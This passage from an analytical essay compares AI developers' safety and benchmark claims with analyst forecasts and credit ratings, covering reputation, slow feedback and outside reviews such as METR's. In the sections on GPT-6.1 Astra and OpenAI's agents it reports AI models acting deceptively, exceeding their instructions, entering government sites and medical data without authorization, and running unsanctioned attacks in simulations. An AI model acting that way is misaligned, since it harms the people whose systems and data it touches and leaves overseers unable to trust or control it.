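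Developers also release new models very quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, added the Sol and Luna models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Hunt's argument applies to only some of the claims that come with these releases. Each version goes to much the same customers under the same brand, so a developer that exaggerates how well one model writes software will find the next one harder to sell. Reputation should work reasonably well for such claims, but less well for claims about dangers that no earlier model posed, because the developer has no record of judging them. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level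 for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, which its earlier models never reached.

A share sale raises g. Anthropic's raised $81.3 billion, so if a rosier account of its models had added 5% to the price, the company would have collected about $4 billion more. With δ at 0.9 and p at 0.5, the prospect of losing $0.9 billion of profit a year would deter it. With p at 0.01, the loss would have to be $45 billion a year, which isn't far below all the *revenue* that Goldman Sachs forecast for 2026. Securities law is a further deterrent. Anthropic also has more reason to be honest than a company that sells shares only once, because it will probably need investors again to pay for the computing power it has committed to buy.

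Competition could make developers impatient. A company that believes the next two years will settle who leads the industry has little reason to protect its reputation in year ten. One Anthropic statement that critics object to, "you can't do safety from second place", at least shows how much weight the company puts on staying ahead. But a developer that expects to be enormously profitable later has a larger π to protect, so the effect could go either way.

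The condition AI developers meet least well is having repeat buyers for their forecasts. Bond investors lose money when a rating is too generous, and they can remember which agency issued it. An AI developer's customers buy the model, not the risk report, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who had never been customers. Governments, employees and outside reviewers do read these reports repeatedly, but they can punish a developer only if they control something it needs.

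### The model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Customers value persistence, so the company gave up something it could have sold.

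The decision had downsides for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that it came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The reputation argument depends on customers rewarding caution, but these customers were threatening to punish it. Jackson expected people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but noted signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

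Still, OpenAI made the decision while a lot of people were watching. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. If OpenAI had released a more deceptive successor that October, outsiders would probably have noticed. This case fits the repeated-game argument, which predicts restraint when p is high. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a worrying result that only its own staff could see.

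The evidence we have on that is less flattering. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, so we don't know when it would have told the public. Jackson also writes that after OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. The delay may have had ordinary causes, but it resembles the rating committee's silence about its faulty model.

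The sacrifice was also temporary. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. I would count OpenAI's acceptance of a several-week delay as real evidence of restraint.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

Some of what developers say about safety is a promise, and reputation is often the only thing that enforces voluntary promises. OpenAI separates its voluntary promises from its legal duties. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets requirements in California and the European Union, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned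 reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The new rules may be stricter, but a company that can revise its rules just as a model reaches the top threshold can avoid being seen to break them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for increasingly capable models, is the clearer case. The company had committed to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Version 3 of the policy dropped that commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, which includes this change. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

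The defense has some force. If one careful company stops, less careful ones may take the lead, and withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it in secret. But the result is discouraging as a test of reputation. Detection was certain, because Anthropic published the change itself. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic still completed a record share sale. We can't know whether it would have raised even more with the old commitment in place, but any penalty was too small to see from outside. Losing critics' trust does a company little harm if its customers and investors don't share their concerns.

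Amodei answered Calvin on October 21 with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. In the most striking one, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but held back their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the four-month delay used up much of the time in which Anthropic had something unique to sell. Amodei also listed refusing to sell to companies based in China, backing California's AI safety law SB 53, and adopting biological safeguards so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

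Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei picked nine decisions that favor his company and Calvin picked nine that don't, so neither list shows how Anthropic usually behaves. Only Anthropic could compile a complete list of the times its safety staff asked for a delay and what management decided each time, which would be far more informative.

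Even that list would leave Mathis and colleagues' problem unsolved. An honest company makes costly safe choices, but so does an opportunistic one that is still building its reputation. The two behave differently only when the gain from cheating is large enough, and by then people have already relied on the reputation. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, suggests how this could happen without dishonesty. He argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. A company that is sure of its good motives may examine a convenient conclusion less carefully.

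I give more weight to another item on Amodei's list, his June 2026 essay on AI policy. In it he called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks including biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such tests would raise p for Anthropic and its competitors, which a company planning to mislead people would not want. But Calvin complained that a draft bill Anthropic later shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better.

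## How soon a claim can be checked

When an analyst forecasts a company's quarterly earnings, the analyst and everyone who read the forecast find out within a few months how good it was. A rating agency may wait years to see whether a corporate borrower defaults. If it is rating a new kind of security, the first real test may be a financial crisis. Nobody can punish a false claim until they can tell it from a true one, so concern for reputation does less to keep forecasters honest when feedback is slow.

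Delay also makes the eventual penalty smaller, because an agency cares less about losses that start later. In the repeated game, exposure came after one year and the deterrent was pδπ/(1 − δ). If exposure comes after T years instead, the deterrent is

pδᵀπ/(1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9 and exposure is certain, delaying exposure from one year to ten cuts the deterrent from 9π, or nine years' income, to about 3.5π. For an impatient agency with a δ of 0.5, the same delay cuts it from π to 0.002π, which is less than a day's income. A long delay usually lowers p as well, because after ten years people can hardly tell an inflated rating from bad luck.

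### A second opinion on quarterly earnings

Banking conflicts seem to have little effect on the forecasts that investors can check soonest. Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen studied 3,000 analysts at 163 firms between 1994 and 2003. According to CXO Advisory's summary of their 2005 draft, the bias and accuracy of quarterly earnings forecasts were not systematically related to the employers' conflicts of interest. Forecasts of long-term growth, which take years to check, were more optimistic at firms that depended more on brokerage business.

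Quarterly forecasts are still biased, but usually downward. Managers like to announce earnings that beat expectations, so an analyst can please them with a slightly low forecast just before the announcement, even while recommending the shares. Managers can reward the analyst with information and access.

Jame, Markov and Wolfe (2018), in *Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?*, studied what happened when these forecasts faced competition. Estimize is a free website where professional investors, students and hobbyists post their own earnings forecasts. It shows their average next to the analysts'. The contributors' forecasts are about as accurate as the analysts' and have almost no bias. Jame and colleagues matched each of the 616 companies that contributors began to follow in 2012 to a similar company that had no forecasts on the site by 2015.

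In the three years before 2012, the followed companies beat analysts' earnings forecasts by an average of 0.14% of the share price. In the three years after, the average gap was 0.04%. On a $50 share, that is a fall from 7 cents a quarter to 2 cents. At the matched companies, the gap grew by 0.03 percentage points.

Several details suggest that analysts did not improve just by copying better forecasts from the site. The bias did not fall more when there were Estimize forecasts to copy. It fell more when many of the analysts in the average were close to management, such as those whose employers had underwritten the company's shares. Accuracy improved only where the bias had been worst. Analysts with a history of unusually low forecasts also shifted their coverage away from companies on the site, as if to avoid the comparison.

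The main weakness is that contributors chose which companies to follow and preferred large, familiar ones. Companies that joined the site in 2013 attracted only two or three contributors each per quarter, and analysts' bias on those companies did not fall significantly.

Analysts became less biased in the short-term forecasts that Estimize had started to cover, but their longer-term forecasts and stock recommendations stayed as biased as before. The study's published version, *Can FinTech Competition Improve Sell-Side Research Quality?* (2021), reports the same difference. This leaves open whether outside checking could also reduce bias in long-term forecasts, because Estimize hardly covered them. More than 90% of its forecasts were for the current quarter, and it carried no recommendations.

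Quick feedback alone was therefore not enough to remove the bias, which had survived decades of quarterly earnings reports before Estimize. A company that beats its forecast may just have had a good quarter, so investors needed an unbiased forecast from the same date to see that the analysts' forecast had been too low.

### How long a rare failure takes to show

Ratings are harder to check because good borrowers rarely default. Suppose an agency has rated n bonds and none has defaulted. If each bond had the same chance q of defaulting, independently of the others, the probability of that clean record was (1 − q)ⁿ. We can ask how high q could have been before a clean record became a real surprise, say an event with only a 5% chance:

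(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

When q is small, the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So

q ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rate could therefore be as high as about 10% after 30 cases without a failure, and about 1% after 300. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, an agency needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

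It also takes time to catch an agency that is too generous. Suppose it says each bond in a group has a 0.1% chance of defaulting each year, when the true figure is 0.5%. An investor who holds 200 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no default in the first year. A single default wouldn't prove the agency wrong either. With 600 such bonds, at least one default in a year would be very likely at the true rate, but there would also be a 45% chance of that if the agency's figure were right.

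Agencies rate thousands of companies, so investors can eventually check corporate ratings. Defaults cluster in recessions, though, which makes each case weaker evidence. Investors had no comparable record for CDOs, and Griffin and Tang's sample covered only 916 deals over ten years. Even if every deal had performed perfectly and independently, that record would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below 0.33%. But many of the deals depended on the same housing market, and investors learned how reliable the ratings were when that market fell.

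### Retesting benchmark scores

Among AI developers' claims, public benchmark scores are the closest to quarterly earnings, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test within days or weeks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, did this for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. Anthropic had reported 74.9% for Opus 4.1, and Epoch measured 73.2%. xAI had reported 87.5% for Grok 4, and Epoch measured 87%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement was rare.

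This test could have missed a small bias. Epoch's measurements had a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so a single model's score would have had to be about 5 points too high to stand out. Seven of the eight scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were above Epoch's figure. On average they were 1.1 points higher, with a standard error of about 1 point. That difference is consistent with honest reporting, but also with developers routinely adding a point or two.

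Donahue (2026) found a larger gap in *Close, But How Close?*, after collecting 194 cases in which a developer and an independent tester had run the same model on the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions, was one of the main sources. On average, the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55, according to SPAR, the research fellowship program behind the project). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

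The average of 5.0 should be read with some caution. Donahue used a language model to match model names and benchmarks across databases, and an audit of the project found 27 methodological issues. SPAR's methods page, *How We Built This*, also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0. The comparison excluded most scores because nobody independent had tested the same model on the same benchmark.

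The two results can both be right. GPQA Diamond is simple to run, while some of the 15 benchmarks behind Donahue's figure depend much more on the setup. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, shifted scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Even GPQA used to be more sensitive to setup. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude, while Epoch AI measured 55% and attributed the difference to settings. Gaps of this size can arise without cheating, although a developer can choose the setup that gives its model the best score.

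In one recent dispute over a test setup, the developer was largely right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official results for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The testers' software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products, so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old moves. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

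The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the test. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. Someone who automatically preferred the independent number would have badly underestimated what customers could get from either model.

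OpenAI still had an interest in the outcome. The higher score put Sol ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, but the comparison probably favored OpenAI, since Sol had also done better on the public games under the standard setup.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how fast people can catch a changed number. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement from the same afternoon. On a mathematics benchmark, the score for Anthropic's competing Fable 5.1 model went from 87.8% to 78%, and later to 83%. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. Some changes helped competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a healthcare test. OpenAI said that results vary by a few points between runs and that it had made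 the changes to give its best estimates.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also rose, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published announcement. In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 98.6% at its maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower one, so OpenAI seems to have switched to reporting the best score from six effort settings. Its announcement did disclose that scores were the highest achieved at any effort level.

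Outsiders could check the ARC-AGI-3 score because ARC Prize had run the test itself, but they could not check the hallucination rate, which came from OpenAI's own test. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card did not even give the number of questions. OpenAI corrected the hallucination rate within a day, but readers had to take its word for both versions.

Retests also can't correct for scores that a developer leaves out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and reproduced the GPQA score its developer had reported. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the model looked about two months behind the best American models. On the tests that CAISI (2026) had committed to before seeing any results, it was about eight months behind. On one private programming test, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's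 GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI has an interest in an American lead, but committing to the tests in advance limited how far it could pick them to suit that interest.

Confirming one of a developer's scores is weak evidence that the others are accurate. Every model passed Epoch's comparison, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which had a gap of 2.8 points. Yet Forlini notes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" Llama 4's benchmark results.

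### Forecasts with a deadline

Executives' forecasts take longer to resolve, and their exact wording matters more. The table scores six well-known ones as of early December 2026. It includes Elon Musk because his companies develop the Grok models and Tesla's self-driving software.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Missed |
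| Amodei, August 2023 | An hour's conversation with a model could be like one with a well-educated person | August 2026 | Met, though "could" made it hard to miss |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed as worded |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern at OpenAI | September 2026 | Probably met, but without an agreed test |
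| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Early 2027 | Open |

Musk's robotaxi forecast is the easiest to score, because it had a number and a date. Tesla had no robotaxis in service in 2020. It began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with a human monitor in each car.

Musk's forecast about intelligence depends on what "smarter" means, but a model smarter than any human should at least match an average person at unfamiliar games. In July 2026, seven months after the deadline, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games even with OpenAI's preferred settings, while OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. Two months later, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels where they were compared. Musk was wrong about the date, but anyone who dismissed the whole idea because of the miss would soon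 have had reason to reconsider.

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, but he did not say whose code, which made the forecast harder to judge. Across the software industry it was plainly false in September 2025. Even Google had said that spring that AI suggestions went into only "well over 30%" of its new code. In October, Amodei said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. In its stock-market filing a year later, where an overstatement could bring legal liability, Anthropic gave no percentage and wrote only of "a large and growing share".

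He also said that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months. Nobody can score that, because "might" covers every outcome.

OpenAI set an internal goal of building an AI research intern, and Altman warned that the company could fail to reach it. He gave no test for whether a system qualifies. By September 2026, models could do much of what a research intern does, and one had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI met the goal on a loose reading, but a skeptic could insist that an intern must run AI experiments from start to finish, and Altman's wording does not establish which reading is right.

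Six forecasts chosen because they are famous can't give a reliable success rate, but they suggest that forecasters face few consequences when they are wrong. Investors have kept funding Musk's companies despite his missed dates. Even fast, public feedback may change nothing if the people who control the money don't act on it.

### Claims that may never be scored

A claim that catastrophic risk is low can't be checked by rerunning a test, and waiting to see whether it holds takes too long to be useful. Suppose a developer says that each new model it releases has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to support that claim at 95% confidence. At one release a month, that would take 250 years.

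A clean record also does little to distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. An observer might start by giving even chances to a catastrophe risk of 0.1% a year and one of 1% a year. After one year without a catastrophe, the observer should give the lower figure a probability of 50.2%, and after ten such years, 52.3%. A developer that claimed a risk of 0.1% when the true figure was 1% would probably go ten years without a catastrophe to contradict it.

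Some parts of a risk report are easier to check. A developer can put a model through 3,000 realistic tests of whether it takes some forbidden action, such as disabling its own monitoring. If the model never does so, and the tests are independent, the rate is probably below 0.1% per test. But a model that faces a million similar situations a day could still misbehave up to a thousand times a day at that rate. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. Many runs of the same model can also share a flaw, in which case the tests are not independent and even three million of them are weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

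Near misses provide some feedback before a catastrophe does. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026 after real cybersecurity incidents, so evidence could, to some extent, test the low rating it gave earlier in the year. An incident can show that a judgment was too optimistic, but a period without incidents does little to show that the judgment was right. Outsiders must therefore judge such claims mainly by the reasoning and tests behind them.

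### When insiders knew more

Slow feedback makes it easier for dishonest forecasters to mislead, but it doesn't make an interested party's forecast worse than an outsider's. Company insiders have a motive to mislead, but they also know things that nobody else does. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' forecasts of their own companies' annual earnings with analysts' forecasts. Analysts were more accurate when a company's results moved with wider economic factors, such as national output or energy prices. Managers were more accurate when the results depended on their own decisions, which outsiders found hard to anticipate.

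*Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that managers' forecasts became more accurate relative to analysts' in downturns, even though a downturn comes from the wider economy, which might seem to favor analysts. The researchers attribute this to managers being better able to judge how a downturn will affect their own company. Investors also reacted more strongly to managers' bad news in those periods, and share prices did not bounce back in the following weeks, as they would have after a panic.

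A similar case arose in 2026 over how much AI was speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recounts that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the large developers, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR had not expected a substantial acceleration either. In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and about six weeks later METR estimated that progress at the company was roughly twice as fast as before.

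METR attributed most, but not all, of that acceleration to AI, so AI's own contribution may have been around 1.5 times or somewhat more. This is closer to Anthropic's figure than to Greenblatt's, though METR's estimate was too uncertain to rule out the top of Greenblatt's range. Readers who had discounted Anthropic's figure because of the company's commercial interest in fast progress would have moved away from the best measurement available. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people hadn't expected the result, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing in public.

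Independent forecasters have underestimated AI before. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who had excellent records on other questions but no connection to the field, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. Both estimates proved far too low when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

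Insiders have little advantage in judging an AI system if nobody measures its effects. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. An employee's impression of how much AI helps is therefore weak evidence, even when sincere. Anthropic's estimate deserved more weight because the company also had internal data on how fast its models were improving.

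Amodei's forecast about code fits the pattern that Hutton and colleagues found among managers. He was roughly right about his own company, where he could see the tools in use and influence how quickly people adopted them, but wrong about the rest of the industry, where adoption depended on thousands of employers he had no special knowledge of.

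## What outside checks add, and what weakens them

Analysts became less biased when a free website put unbiased forecasts next to theirs. When a company loses one of the analysts who follow it, the others become more optimistic. But more judges may not always produce more honest judgments. When another agency competes to rate a company's bonds, the ratings may get worse.

### One analyst fewer, one agency more

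Comparing companies that many analysts follow with companies that few follow is a poor way to measure the effects of competition. Analysts tend to avoid companies they have nothing good to say about, so their opinions affect how many of them cover a company. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, avoided this problem by studying mergers between brokers. If two brokers each employ an oil analyst and then merge, the new firm usually keeps only one. The oil companies lose a forecaster for a reason unrelated to their prospects.

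Fifteen such mergers between 1980 and 2005 affected 948 stocks. Compared with similar stocks, these lost about one analyst on average, and within a year the average forecast of their annual earnings had become more optimistic by about 0.15% of the share price. Forecasts for large companies were already too high by 2.7% of the share price on average, so losing one analyst increased the typical bias by about 6%. When Hong and Kacperczyk compared stocks with more and fewer analysts without using the mergers, they found an effect of at most 0.02% of the share price.

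Forecasts also became more optimistic at brokers that took no part in the merger, so the result can't be due only to the merged firms keeping the more optimistic of their two analysts. The effect was much stronger for companies covered by five or fewer analysts.

Losing an analyst might matter most when few cover the company. Suppose each analyst has a 10% chance of being someone the company can't win over. Going from five analysts to four lowers the chance that at least one is independent from 41% to 34%, while going from 21 to 20 lowers it only from 89% to 88%. One independent analyst can be enough to get the others to report bad news, because they look foolish if they ignore it once it is public. Hong and Kacperczyk's example is Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst at Oppenheimer, who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt. More than twenty analysts covered the bank,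 and others soon reported the same problems.

Competition also makes it more expensive for a company to buy favorable forecasts. An analyst who breaks ranks when everyone else is optimistic gets all the attention, as Whitney did before she started her own firm. The company has to make optimism equally rewarding for each analyst, so keeping twenty quiet costs about four times as much as keeping five quiet.

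In *Reputation and Competition* (published in 2011 under a different title), Becker and Milbourn studied what happened when Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). Fitch gained business faster in some industries than in others. Where it was stronger, Moody's and S&P's ratings were more favorable to borrowers, matched bond yields less closely, and predicted defaults less well.

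The two findings are compatible because a company chooses its rating agency but not its analysts. In the earlier formula, a forecaster's bias is B/c, where B is the gain from each unit of optimism and c is how steeply the penalty for error rises. A critic whom the company didn't hire makes errors more visible, which raises c. A competitor for the same contract lets the borrower hire someone else, which raises B. For the analyst who was two percentage points too optimistic, doubling c would cut the bias to one point, and doubling B would raise it to four.

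The evidence on rating agencies is weaker than the evidence from the broker mergers, because Fitch's gains in particular industries weren't random. Bae, Kang and Wang argued in a 2015 reexamination that the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings disappears after controlling for lasting differences between industries.

Competition among rating agencies for clients can also make ratings stricter. A. M. Best had long dominated insurer ratings when S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that S&P set a higher standard than A. M. Best for a similar grade. Strong insurers were willing to pay for the tougher examination because it set them apart from weaker insurers with the same A. M. Best grade. A careful AI developer might hire a strict reviewer for the same reason, if its customers cared about the difference.

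### What an independent rater can't see

Xia (2014), in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, studied how S&P's ratings changed after Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors rather than borrowers, began covering the same companies. S&P's ratings of those companies responded more to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information for investors. S&P still took its fees from borrowers, but anyone could now compare its ratings with those from Egan-Jones.

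Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and S&P might have paid more attention to some of them even without that coverage. Still, the result fits the evidence from the broker mergers well, and it suggests that an outside critic can improve a conflicted rater's work without replacing it.

Replacing conflicted raters' assessments with outside ones could lose useful information, because conflicted raters often know more. Research on corporate fraud found that rating agencies that were paid by issuers and had private information from them foresaw frauds that an investor-paid agency missed. Accounting fraud involves falsifying the public accounts, so an outsider who works only from those accounts starts at a disadvantage.

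A change in US disclosure rules also shows the value of access. In 2000 the SEC barred companies from giving important news to favored analysts before everyone else, but exempted rating agencies. Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005) found that share prices reacted more strongly to rating changes after the rule took effect, as we would expect if agencies still received information that analysts no longer did.

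Statisticians measure the cost of bias and ignorance on the same scale:

average squared error = bias² + spread²

An unbiased outsider whose grades typically miss by three notches in either direction has an average squared error of 9. An insider whose grades are consistently one notch too generous, and typically miss by another notch in either direction on top of that, has an average squared error of 2. The insider's grades are far more useful, and readers who know about the extra notch can subtract it.

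Subtracting a forecaster's average bias works only if the bias is about the same every time. The agency that Griffin and Tang studied inflated the ratings of its weakest CDOs the most, so an investor who subtracted the average bias from every deal would have underrated the strong ones and still overrated the weak ones.

### Ratings that outsiders never see

US insurance companies hold a growing number of bonds with private letter ratings, which an agency gives to the borrower and the investors but does not publish. A higher rating lets the insurer hold less capital against the bond. The borrower wants a high rating because it lowers the interest on the loan, and the insurer often wants one too, so charging investors would not remove the conflict here. Egan-Jones, whose independence seems to have improved S&P's work, has become a prominent seller of private ratings.

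The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators set common standards, has its own office that grades the bonds insurers hold. In the 109 cases where it could compare a private letter rating with its own grade, the private rating was 2.74 notches higher on average. Three notches separate BBB, an investment-grade rating, from BB, which is below investment grade.

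KBRA, a rating agency that competes with the big three, objected that 109 cases were a small sample of a market with thousands of privately rated securities, and that the NAIC had treated its own grades as the correct ones. The NAIC later removed the study from its website.

KBRA has an obvious interest, but both objections are sound. If insurers mainly sought private ratings when they disliked the regulator's grade, the 109 cases would exaggerate the usual gap. A gap between two grades also doesn't show which one is wrong. Griffin and Tang could go further because they also knew which CDOs the agency later downgraded. A large gap in a predictable direction is a good reason to collect data on losses from these bonds, but it can't replace that data.

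### A survey of 16 people

AI reviewers face the same choice between independence and access. METR's dealings with Anthropic illustrate this, because METR reviewed the same claim several times in 2026 with different levels of access.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, and any weaker model it had built, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this argument partly on a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company also relied on evidence it had not published, including its own test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

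METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. It criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It added that people are bad at this kind of self-assessment, as its own trial of programmers had shown. Even if all 16 respondents had given the same answer, almost one in five of their colleagues could still disagree, by the rule of three. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

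METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had asked whether AI could take over research completely, but AI could greatly speed up research before then, and that might itself be dangerous. The speed-up turned out to be the important question later in the year.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Checking only whether Anthropic's conclusion was right would not have revealed that the report's evidence for it was weak, and a developer that relies on weak evidence will eventually reach a wrong conclusion.

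Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to METR's review, so METR published the original review together with an updated one. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would have seen a milder review of a better report and not learned how weak the first report was.

### Just below a factor of two

By August, Anthropic's models were writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its new risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

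Anthropic gave METR a longer, private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that figure was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

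The public statement accurately reflected the company's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold of 2. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the typical error is 0.3 in either direction, the true figure has a 46% chance of exceeding 2. Anthropic thought its estimate erred on the high side, which would make the chance somewhat lower. Even so, a reader of the public version would hardly have guessed that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible.

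The factor of two mattered because of a capability threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

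In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold by then. These judgments are consistent because a warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

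The August statement and the threshold also use slightly different comparisons. According to Benzinga, Anthropic compared its research with how fast it would go without AI, while the threshold compares total progress with an earlier rate. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have made Anthropic 1.8 times as fast. The company could truthfully deny that AI had doubled its speed even though its total progress had reached the threshold.

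In the first days of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

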